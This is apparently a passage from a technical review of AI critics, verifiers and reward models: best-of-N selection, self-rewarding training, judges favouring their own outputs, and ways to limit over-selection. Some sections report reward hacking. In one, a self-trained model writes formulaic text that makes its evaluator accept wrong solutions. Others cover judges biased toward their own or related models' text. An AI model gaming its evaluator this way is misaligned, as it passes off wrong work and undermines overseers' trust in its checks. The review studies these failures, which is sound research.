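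On competition problems from MATH, the writing verifier needed only five solutions to match what the ordinary verifier achieved with 32, or 6.4 times fewer. But it checked each solution 32 times, so it wrote 160 pieces of reasoning, while the ordinary verifier read 32 solutions and wrote nothing. The method therefore generates fewer solutions but uses more compute to judge them. It can take less compute than this suggests, since on college mathematics a single check per solution was enough to beat the ordinary verifier.

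Critics benefited from training as well as from writing before they scored. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, once trained this way, chose better solutions than Gemini 1.0 Pro did when it was only prompted to reason and vote the same number of times. Gemini was the more capable model and had generated the training data.

### Critiques without an answer key

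Without an answer key, the signal has to come from human preferences between responses. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had language models critique each response on matters such as correctness, style and whether it followed the instructions, then added the critiques to the reward model's input. High-quality critiques made the reward model more accurate and reduced the number of human comparisons it needed. The reward model did not write critiques itself, so every new response needed one from another model.

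Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, trained one model, Critic-RM, both to write critiques and to score responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote ten critiques of each response in a set of preference pairs, each ending with a rating from 1 to 10. The researchers kept a pair only if the response that people preferred had the higher average rating. They then used the same Llama model to pick the best critiques or to merge critiques into summaries.

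Critic-RM first learned to write the surviving critiques, then to predict the human preference from the response and critique together. The order mattered because critique writing benefits from several passes over varied examples, while a reward model soon overfits. Reversing the order, or giving both skills equal weight throughout, lowered accuracy.

RewardBench is a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known. A standard reward model with the same starting point and training pairs as Critic-RM chose correctly in 86.4 per cent of pairs. The better version of Critic-RM reached 90.5 per cent with one critique per response and 91.0 per cent when it averaged the scores from 32. With one critique, the largest gain was on safety questions, from 83.8 to 94.1 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. A reward model with 340 billion parameters and no critiques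 reached 92.0 per cent. Yu and colleagues also used the models to pick the best of 16 responses on MT-Bench. Critic-RM picked higher-rated responses than the standard reward model did, for both an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter generator.

DeepSeek-GRM, a critic with 27 billion parameters, adds another layer of writing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained it to begin by writing principles for judging the particular request, then to critique every response by those principles, and finally to rate each from 1 to 10. The training had two stages:

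1. Fine-tuning on the model's own judgements, after discarding those that failed to rate the best response highest. The researchers also discarded requests on which every sampled judgement was right, since these were too easy to teach anything.
2. Reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 if the best response got the highest rating outright, and −1 otherwise.

When the model kept getting a request wrong, the researchers sometimes told it which response was best and asked for a critique. Like STaR's rationalization, this produces training data for hard cases. However, the model sometimes repeated the hinted verdict without arguing for it, especially on reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues consider this a reason to add reinforcement learning, in which the model gets no hints.

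DeepSeek-GRM judges the same responses many times, in shuffled order, and adds up the ratings. A second, smaller-output critic, which the researchers call a meta reward model, can score the judgements themselves so that only the better half count. Average accuracy across several reward-model benchmarks rose as follows:

| Judgements per request | Sum of all ratings | Sum of the better half |
|---|---|---|
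| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

An ordinary LLM judge that the researchers trained from the same base model, on the suitable parts of the same data, gained only 0.6 points from eight judgements. DeepSeek-GRM's training method therefore seems to have made repeated judgements more useful. Filtering eight judgements also worked better than adding up 32. However, a Bradley–Terry reward model built on the same data, which scores without writing first, did better on tasks with checkable answers. It scored 66.7 per cent, against 63.2 per cent for DeepSeek-GRM with all 32 judgements and the filter. These figures all measure whether a critic identifies the best of a few given responses, not how much a generator's output improves when the critic chooses from it.

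None of these training signals tests whether the critique is right. A critic that prefers the better response for a bad reason still passes the filter and earns the reward. *EnGRICH* (2026) measures the reasons directly. GPT-5.5 turns a human annotator's written feedback on two responses into a checklist, then matches the claims in a critic's critique to the items one by one. A critique scores well if it covers much of the checklist and makes few other claims. This method relies on another language model and penalises true observations that the annotator didn't mention. But it can catch a correct verdict reached for bad reasons, which accuracy alone would count as a success.

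### How text becomes a number

However much a critic writes, best-of-N still needs a way to rank the candidates. The simplest is to ask for a rating and read off the number, but this throws information away. Suppose a judge rates two essays from 1 to 5 and gives the possible ratings these probabilities:

| Essay | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 | Most likely rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
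| First | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |
| Second | 30% | 60% | 10% | 4 | 3.8 |

The essays tie if a program uses only the most likely rating. The first essay has a higher expected rating, which is the sum of each possible rating multiplied by its probability. Using the expected rating takes no extra computation because a language model already calculates these probabilities before it outputs a token, but many commercial models don't reveal them.

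Averaging many sampled ratings would approach the same expected values, but more slowly. When the critic reasons before it rates, repeated runs can also follow different lines of argument. Zhang and colleagues average over 32 such lines. Repetition can only remove errors that vary from run to run, so in Iyengar's experiments it did little for judges that kept accepting the same wrong answers.

A developer can also split the judgement into criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and average the critic's scores. This stops the critic from fixing on whichever quality is most noticeable, but the developer has to choose the criteria and their weights. With equal weights, an essay that scores 5 for clarity and 1 for accuracy gets the same average as one that scores 3 on both, though few readers would call them equally good.

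Comparing two candidates is easier for many judges than rating one alone. Comparisons don't automatically produce a ranking, since a judge may rank A above B, B above C and C above A. A tournament that compares every pair ranks the candidates by counting wins, but it takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons for N candidates, or 190 for 20.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method that researchers in speech recognition and machine translation used long before chatbots, compares candidates with one another without asking which is better. It needs only a measure of similarity, u, and picks the candidate y with the highest average similarity to the others:

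(1/N) × Σ u(y, yⱼ).

Suppose summaries A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C of 0.5, and B and C of 0.3. A's average similarity to the other two is 0.65, B's is 0.55 and C's is 0.4, so the method returns A. The name comes from treating each of the other candidates as a possible right answer and choosing the candidate with the lowest expected loss. If the similarity u is 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they don't, the method becomes majority voting. It therefore extends voting to essays and translations, where no two candidates are identical. It also has the same weakness as voting, because a mistake that most candidates share will look typical and an unusually good answer will look like an outlier.

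### LLM-as-a-Verifier

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods to judge AI agents and measured what each contributed. The main test was Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The critic, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no special training. It read the full records of two attempts at the same task and rated each on a 20-point scale of letters, so that each rating was a single token.

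The score R of an attempt is

R = (1/CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) × φ(v_g).

Here v_g is one of the G possible rating tokens, p(v_g) is the probability the critic gives it, and φ(v_g) is the number it stands for. The innermost sum is an expected rating. The other two sums, divided by CK, average these ratings over K repeated evaluations and C criteria.

Kwok and colleagues measured how often the score ranked a successful attempt above a failed one:

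| What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rating tokens, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeated evaluations, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Criteria, from any one to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the attempt met every requirement, whether its final output had the expected form, and whether its logs were free of signs of failure. The rows come from separate experiments, so the gains can't simply be added. Each gain is a few points, and most of the gain from repetition comes from the first few evaluations.

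Kwok and colleagues attribute the effect of more rating tokens to a higher signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average gap between the scores of successful and failed attempts divided by the gap's standard deviation. But this ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps were normally distributed, that increase would raise accuracy from 78.1 to 78.8 per cent, much less than the measured gain.

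### How much ties matter

A judge that output only its most likely rating gave both attempts the same score in 27 per cent of comparisons. Averaging 16 such ratings reduced this to 5.5 per cent, and with expected ratings there were no ties at all. In one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other gave up waiting and tested its query against an altered copy of the database. The critic noticed this flaw but described it in mild terms. Kwok and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times:

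| Scoring method | Right attempt ahead | Tie | Wrong attempt ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 5-point scale | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected rating, 5-point scale | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected rating, 20-point scale | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The table makes the first method look much worse than it is, because a system that has to return one attempt can break ties at random and would then choose correctly about 56 times in 100. The expected rating raises that to 69 or 77, but it sometimes ranks the wrong attempt first, which the coarse judge never did by itself.

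Breaking ties at random matters even more in another of the paper's comparisons. GPT-5.5's token probabilities aren't available, so Kwok and colleagues had it write its reasoning and passed this to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied the expected ratings. The combination ranked 80.1 per cent of pairs correctly, against 74.9 per cent for GPT-5.5's own whole-number ratings. But the second figure counts ties as failures, and 10.9 per cent of the pairs were ties. If random tie-breaking got half of those right, GPT-5.5's own ratings would reach about 80.4 per cent and the combination would have no advantage. The same is true with 16 evaluations per pair. Finer scores clearly helped on the database task, but published accuracy figures can exaggerate the benefit if a judge with coarser scores gets no credit for ties.

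### Choosing among 20 attempts with 74 comparisons

To turn pairwise scores into a choice, Kwok and colleagues rescale R to run from 0 to 1 and put the difference between two attempts' scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each attempt a share of a win. A perfect score against the worst possible one earns only 1/(1 + e^−1), or 0.73 of a win, and the loser gets the other 0.27. The curve is nearly straight over this range, so the tournament mostly adds up margins of victory, and an attempt that loses narrowly gets almost as much credit as the winner.

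Their pivot tournament avoids comparing every pair:

1. Arrange the N attempts in a random ring and compare each with its neighbours. Every attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any preference the critic has for one position.
2. Take the k attempts with the best average results as pivots.
3. Compare every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
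4. Return the attempt with the highest average share of wins over all its comparisons.

The number of comparisons is at most

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2.

With 20 attempts and 3 pivots, this comes to 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons, instead of 190. The true number is a little lower because the algorithm skips pairs it has already compared in the ring. In the paper's main experiments, each comparison used three criteria and eight repeats, or 24 calls to the critic, so 74 comparisons would still take 1,776 calls for a single task, compared with 4,560 for all 190.

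Kwok and colleagues tested the tournament on 20 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task:

| Method | Comparisons over all tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | – | 52.6% |
| 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

A single pivot achieves nearly 90 per cent of the gain with a fifth of the comparisons. Thousands of further comparisons add only about a point and a half, so a developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more from alternatives such as more attempts or a stronger critic.

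The paper's best-known result is 86.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench V2, with the critic choosing from five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task. A single attempt succeeded 83.1 per cent of the time, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1 per cent of the tasks, so selection gained 3.4 of a possible 9 points. Kwok and colleagues also report that at least one attempt succeeded on 98.9 per cent of the tasks, but that figure pools the attempts of every system on the public leaderboard. On 89 tasks, the gain from selection is about three more successes out of a possible eight, and some of those could be luck. The experiment with 20 attempts, where selection added more than 13 points, is better evidence that the method works.

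Gains elsewhere were mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, the critic chose among three attempts, each from a different generator, and reached 78.2 per cent, against 76.8 for the best single generator and a coverage of 84.4. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised accuracy from 71.5 to 90.0 per cent, compared with 83.3 for an ordinary judge that rated each answer separately and 86.0 for V1, an earlier pairwise method. On HMMT, another competition, the critic and V1 tied at 73.3 per cent, though V1 used more comparisons.

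### Judging stories and arguments

Researchers can use the hidden tests in each Terminal-Bench task to check whether the critic chose well, but a short story has no such tests. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) instead compares critics' choices with readers' preferences between pairs of stories from Reddit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the judges that were only prompted, agreed with readers on 73 per cent of pairs. Critics trained on about 44,000 other pairs agreed on 78 per cent, and an ordinary reward model did as well as a generative one. Examples of what readers like therefore seem to have helped critics judge stories more than the form of the critic did.

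*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* deals with philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy, where even experts can't look up the right answer. Its critic, Qwen 3.6-27B, reads an argument and a critique of it, then rates the critique. The dataset contains expert ratings but few written explanations, because writing an explanation takes an expert far longer than giving a rating. The researchers therefore trained the critic to rate without writing anything. It assigns probabilities to the digits 0 to 9, and the score is their expected value.

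Training directly on that expected value would have let a critic give a middling rating by putting half its probability on the lowest digit and half on the highest. The researchers instead trained it to match a bell curve of probabilities centred on the expert's rating, so that small errors are penalised less than large ones.

Before training, reasoning in writing lowered Qwen's ranking error from 0.108 to 0.100, averaged over three runs. It lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, from 0.065 to 0.050. Training helped Qwen much more than written reasoning did. On one split of the data, three passes through the training set lowered Qwen's error from 0.111 to 0.076, and twelve passes lowered it to 0.053, using only 262 rated critiques.

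Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated at 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained critic scored 29 per cent of them at 0.9 or higher, while the trained critic scored none that high. For equally poor critiques written by people, the share fell from 10 per cent to zero. The untrained critic may have scored fluent, confident prose as if it were good reasoning. The test set was also somewhat unfair to the untrained critic, because the researchers had screened the model-written critiques with other judge models, and this favoured critiques that such models tend to overrate.

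The trained critic kept most of its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not just memorised phrases. It could still be relying on another superficial feature that survives rewording. It overrated none of the 58 worthless critiques, but if its true error rate were one in a hundred, a sample of that size would still contain no errors 56 per cent of the time. That error rate is enough to spoil best-of-N at large N. The researchers have not yet optimised a generator against this critic, and they expect reward hacking to be "a major challenge" when somebody does.

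### Benchmark success and real outcomes

Coding agents have hidden tests on benchmarks but usually not in daily use, where a developer may change her mind halfway through a session or accept a change and rewrite it a week later. *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), a blog post by the coding-agent developer OpenHands, compares critics trained on different signals by how well they predict what happened to real code. It measures this with AUC, the chance that a critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

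| Training signal | AUC on real outcomes |
|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.45–0.48 |
| Whether the project accepted the change | 0.58 |
| Whether the code survived in the project | 0.69 |

The critic trained only on benchmarks did no better than guessing, evidently because code that passes a fixed set of tests isn't necessarily code that a team wants to keep.

Real outcomes are scarce. OpenHands could match only about 4 per cent of work segments with a record of whether the code survived. A segment runs from a user's request to the end of the agent's response. To use the rest, the company labelled every segment with 24 features of the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or changing more than the user asked for, and trained the critic to predict these features along with the outcome. The critic scores the agent's whole conversation and actions rather than just the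 final code, and is small enough to score a session in about a second.

When this critic chose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, it picked a working one 73.8 per cent of the time, compared with 57.9 per cent for a random choice. The test included only tasks on which some attempts worked and others failed. Selection can't change the outcome of any other task, so if half of a benchmark's tasks were of this kind, the gain over the whole benchmark would be about 8 points instead of 16. On outcomes from real projects, the critic's AUC of 0.69 means that it ranks a failure above a success nearly one time in three.

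## Models that score their own outputs

Training a critic requires labels, which people are slow to supply. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model label responses for harmlessness. An assistant with 52 billion parameters wrote two responses to a prompt meant to provoke harmful output. A separate feedback model read both responses and one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, such as an instruction to pick the response a wise and friendly person would give. The probabilities it gave to the answers "A" and "B" became the label. Anthropic collected 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained an ordinary reward model on the mixture for use in reinforcement learning.

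When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these labels to between 40 and 60 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60 per cent label corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, while a 99 per cent label corresponds to a gap of 4.6.

Human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human harm labels. But the raters were told to prefer responses that engaged with the request, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion, so the comparison somewhat favoured the AI labels. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

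### One round of self-rewarding

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave one model both jobs. They fine-tuned Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Another version of Llama 2 had written the judging examples, and the researchers kept those whose scores agreed with human rankings. They called the result M1. The next round went as follows:

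1. Llama 2-Chat, which stayed fixed, wrote new prompts.
2. M1 wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. M1 rated each response three times out of 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers averaged the three ratings.
4. The highest- and lowest-rated responses became a preference pair, unless their ratings were equal.
5. DPO trained M1 on 3,964 such pairs, which produced M2.

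M2 then repeated the process with 6,942 pairs to produce M3.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 characters |
| M2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 characters |
| M3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 characters |

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" reports three iterations, but the first model, M1, learned only from the starting data, so the model trained on its own scores just twice. Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off eventually, but two rounds are too few to show where. Mathematics and reasoning improved little. GPT-4 judged the comparisons between models, and it may have favoured longer responses. Blind human comparisons on 50 prompts agreed with GPT-4, though the raters were the researchers. Fine-tuning on high-scoring responses alone, as in rejection sampling, didn't help.

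The rise in judging accuracy is the more surprising result, because neither round added examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following instructions for judging. However, they measured accuracy on responses that people had written, so the model may not have improved at ranking its own responses, which is what the loop requires. The loop also relied on an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, which compared successive checkpoints to decide when each round of training should stop.

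### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives the model a third job, comparing its own judgements. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each round had 5,000 prompts, with seven responses per prompt and 11 judgements per response, for a total of about 385,000 judgements. For each prompt, they took the response whose scores varied most and had the model compare pairs of its judgements, deciding which applied the scoring rules more accurately. They then used the best and worst judgements as a DPO pair to train the judge. To keep responses from getting longer, they also chose the shortest response with a near-top score as the winner and the longest with a near-bottom score as the loser.

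The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, rose from 22.9 per cent to 39.4 per cent after four rounds. The same loop without judge training reached 35.5 per cent. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1 per cent with judge training and 27.3 per cent without it. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the advantage there is uncertain.

The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, because the comparisons of judgements had become badly biased. The model preferred the judgement that gave the higher score 63 per cent of the time at first, and 98 per cent of the time after one round. Training on these choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones.

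There is also little evidence that the judge became much better. On 170 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had ranked, its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.5 to 59.5 per cent (excluding ties), which could easily be due to chance. In another test, the model picked the best and worst of seven responses, and GPT-4 checked the order. After four rounds, they agreed 79 per cent of the time with judge training and 78 per cent without it. The gap had been larger after two rounds, at 72 against 60 per cent, so judge training may have helped mainly by producing better pairs early on.

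### Shared knowledge and shared mistakes

Having a model score its own outputs is attractive because the critic can improve along with the generator, with no new human labels and only one model to run. In the first round of Meta-Rewarding, training an 8-billion-parameter model on its own scores gave it a win rate of 27.9 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent when an outside reward model with 34 billion parameters did the scoring. The researchers suspect that the larger model did worse because it favoured long responses.

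The main objection is that the critic and the generator have the same gaps in knowledge. A model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may write that answer and then rate it as correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a simple version of this. If training rewards a model for giving the most common answer among its own samples, the probability of its most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. A majority vote also fails when a wrong answer is the most common one, but it leaves the right answer among the candidates, where a better critic could find it, while this kind of training would eliminate it.

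*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability for a response. With a KL penalty of strength 1, each ideal round of reinforcement learning would square every probability and rescale the results to add up to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent would move to 47, 26 and 26 after one round, 61, 19 and 19 after two, and 83, 8 and 8 after three. If the first answer is right, accuracy more than doubles without the model learning anything new. This fits Yuan and colleagues' observation that their training mostly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

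A written judgement can do better than this when the model recognises its own mistakes, but the generator can also learn to exploit it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations became more accurate at first. Its accuracy later collapsed while the reward kept rising, because it had learned to write formulaic text that made the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Including the true answer in the evaluator's instructions for 1 per cent of prompts prevented the collapse. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained on self-verification inserted stray non-English tokens into stories.

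### Preference for a model's own writing

A judge might also favour text because the judge wrote it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. In each pair of models, each model gave the probability that its own summaries were better than the other's. The two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, and a higher total means that at least one model is favouring itself. The total exceeded 100 per cent for every pair.

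GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, their preference for those summaries grew in proportion. On one of the two datasets, swapping the authorship labels made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prefer whichever summary was labelled as their own. These results suggest that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them, though Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation doesn't prove it.

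Later work found a simpler explanation for much of the effect. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer over another model's right one just because it can't tell which is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated this from self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer and asking again. They counted as self-preference only the extra probability that the judge gave to its own answer than to the substitute. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

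On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave its own wrong answers a 33.5 per cent chance of being better, but it gave other models' wrong answers an even higher chance. On open-ended instructions, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters showed an apparent 44-point preference for its own outputs, of which 23 points remained after the control. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the controlled preference was near zero for models of up to 3 billion parameters and rose to 5, 9 and 12 points for those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. These results cover one family on one dataset, but they give no reason to expect larger models to be free of the bias.

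*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten more recent judges. Without controls for confounds, Kimi K2.6 rated its own outputs 1.09 points higher than other models' outputs on average and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once those controls were added.

These corrections offer little reassurance about self-rewarding loops. A judge that prefers a wrong answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge damages the training data as much as one that recognises its own style. A fixed bonus for the judge's own writing does no harm when the judge wrote all four candidates, since each gets the same bonus. It matters when a pool contains candidates from several generators or when a developer uses the judge to compare models. If the bonus instead depended on how predictable the text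 is to the judge, the most typical candidate would get the largest bonus, which could distort a self-rewarding loop. Some of the research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) supports a link between the bonus and predictability.

Using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour generators trained on data written by the judge itself, a model related to it by inheritance, or another model in its family. The paper considers this bias harder to detect than earlier biases, presumably because the judge never scores its own text. *Play Favorites* (2025), which measures such biases statistically, warns that a judge's preference for longer or shorter answers can hide them. A judge that favours long answers but writes short ones might look unbiased even though it overrates its own answers.

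### A jury of independently trained models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compares a model that scores its own candidates with a jury of other models. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and the system returned the candidate whose answer matched the most jurors' answers. In the self-scoring condition, Qwen rated each of its candidates from 0 to 10.

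The last column below is the jury's share of the possible gain, which is the distance from a majority vote over the candidates to a perfect selector:

| Questions | Majority vote | Self-scoring | Jury | Perfect selector | Share captured by jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 67% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 41% |
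| OlympiadBench (674) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 53% |
| GPQA (198) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 13% |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 47% |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 42% |

Self-scoring achieved essentially none of the gain and usually did worse than the vote. The jury achieved the full gain only on AIME 2024, where its 20-point lead over the vote amounts to six problems. The AIME 2025 figure is less certain, because an appendix reports 33.3 per cent for the same jury, no better than the vote.

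The jury seems to have succeeded mostly by solving the problems. When the three jurors and Qwen answered AIME 2024 directly, their majority answer was right 70 per cent of the time, 13 points more than the candidate the jury selected. On the other six sets, the two methods differed by at most slightly more than 3 points. A developer who can run this panel may not need the 12 candidates.

The experiment also changes two things at once, since the jurors are different models and they solve problems instead of rating solutions. Liu ran a more controlled test, comparing a mixed panel of models that each answered once with a single model that answered several times, at the same average accuracy. The mixed panel scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024 but had almost no advantage on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

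Liu acknowledges that the self-scoring prompt was simple, and that using several criteria, pairwise tournaments or debate might narrow the gap. He expects some gap to remain, because a better prompt can't correct a mistake the model doesn't recognise. The jury also needs several models, and its vote doesn't beat the strongest juror when the others are much weaker.

Jurors can share mistakes too. If s is the chance that a wrong juror gives one particular popular wrong answer, the chance that all M jurors agree on it is

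s^M × P(all M are wrong).

Liu measured an average correlation between errors of 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 across families. By his formula, four jurors who are each right half the time would all be wrong on 35, 28 and 26 per cent of problems at those correlations, compared with 6 per cent if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies helps, but their errors are still far from independent. On MMLU-Pro, the whole panel gave the same wrong answer to 14 per cent of questions. In one GPQA question, all four models gave an enthalpy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

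Liu also used agreement to choose training data. A small Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems and trained on those whose answers matched a target. The table gives the gain on MATH-500, in points:

| Target answer | 1.5-billion-parameter generator | 7-billion-parameter generator |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's own majority | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Majority of three other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
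| Answer key | +5.5 | +10.5 |

Only the weaker generator did better with labels from outside models than with its own majority answers. The larger one did about as well with either, probably because more of its majority answers were right. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the larger generator's half-point difference between the two kinds of label isn't meaningful.

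## Limiting over-selection at inference

Even with only one imperfect critic and no way to retrain it, a developer can change how its scores determine which output the user receives. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed over whether best-of-N is a good rule in this situation. Adam Block, now at Columbia University, co-wrote one paper that found it suboptimal and another that found it optimal.

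### A critic that is right on average

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the critic is accurate on the outputs the generator typically writes. More exactly, they assume a small mean-squared error,

ε² = average of (score − gold score)²,

where the average runs over the generator's own outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε² of 0.01 could mean that the critic is off by 0.1 on every answer. It could also mean that the critic is exactly right on 99 answers in 100 and completely wrong on the other one. A critic that is always off by 0.1 never picks an answer more than 0.2 worse than the best candidate. A critic that is completely wrong on one answer in 100 can fail badly at large N, as in the earlier example of the overrated 1 per cent.

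Since the assumption allows either critic, any guarantee has to cover the worse one. Best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as it is in a single sample. The average squared error among selected outputs can therefore rise from ε² to N × ε², and the average error can reach √N × ε. With ε = 0.1, this limit on the average error is 0.2 at N = 4 and 1, the whole scale, at N = 100.

A small N has the opposite problem, because the pool may contain nothing good. Huang and colleagues measure the shortfall in average gold score against some better generator that the developer would like to match. The difficulty of matching it depends on C, the number of times likelier its outputs are than under the original generator, averaged over those outputs. If the original is right 20 per cent of the time and the better generator writes only the right answers, in their original proportions, C is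 5. Up to constant factors, best-of-N falls short by at most

C × ln(1/ε) / N + √N × ε.

The two terms balance when N is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a shortfall of about C^(1/3) × ε^(2/3). No selection rule can guarantee a shortfall below about √C × ε, and in some cases best-of-N can't get that low with any N. For C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the two shortfalls are about 0.08 and 0.02. Both formulas leave out constants, so these values mean little, but the ratio between them grows as the critic improves.

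The rule that reaches the lower figure, which the paper calls inference-time pessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection, β:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the candidates exceed λ by β on average, counting those below it as zero.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with probability (score − λ) / (highest possible score − λ), or zero if it scores below λ.
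4. Return the first one accepted.

The four answers about the blue sky scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If β is 0.1, the cutoff λ is 0.4, because the two highest scores exceed it by 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.1 over the four answers. If these four were typical of the generator, the rule would return the scattering answer three times in four and the rambling history of optics otherwise. Raising N only makes the estimate of λ more precise and makes it less likely that the rule accepts nothing. With β = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as before, however large N is, so rare answers that the critic overrates stay fairly rare.

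To test the rule, Huang and colleagues sampled about 20,000 answers per question and drew subsets of 8,192. On GSM8K, with Mistral-7B as the generator, accuracy changed as follows relative to a single answer:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Regularised rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58.3% | +57.3% |
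| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The rule did better than best-of-N with the weakest critic but worse with the strongest, ArmoRM, apparently because over-selection wasn't a problem with ArmoRM. On one question for which the paper plots the scores (with a different generator), ArmoRM scored a right answer above every wrong one, so more samples could only help. The comparison also favors the rule, since the researchers chose the best β for it but gave best-of-N all 8,192 samples whether or not that many helped.

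With a well-chosen N, best-of-N did about as well as the regularised rule. Huang and colleagues think this is because every answer in these tests was either right or wrong. Restricting a generator to right answers raises the probability of each by the same factor, and they prove that best-of-N is nearly optimal when no output needs a much larger boost than the average one. They expect their rule to have a bigger advantage when grading is finer, such as when marking whole proofs, but left testing this to later work.

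### Choosing by chance, weighted by score

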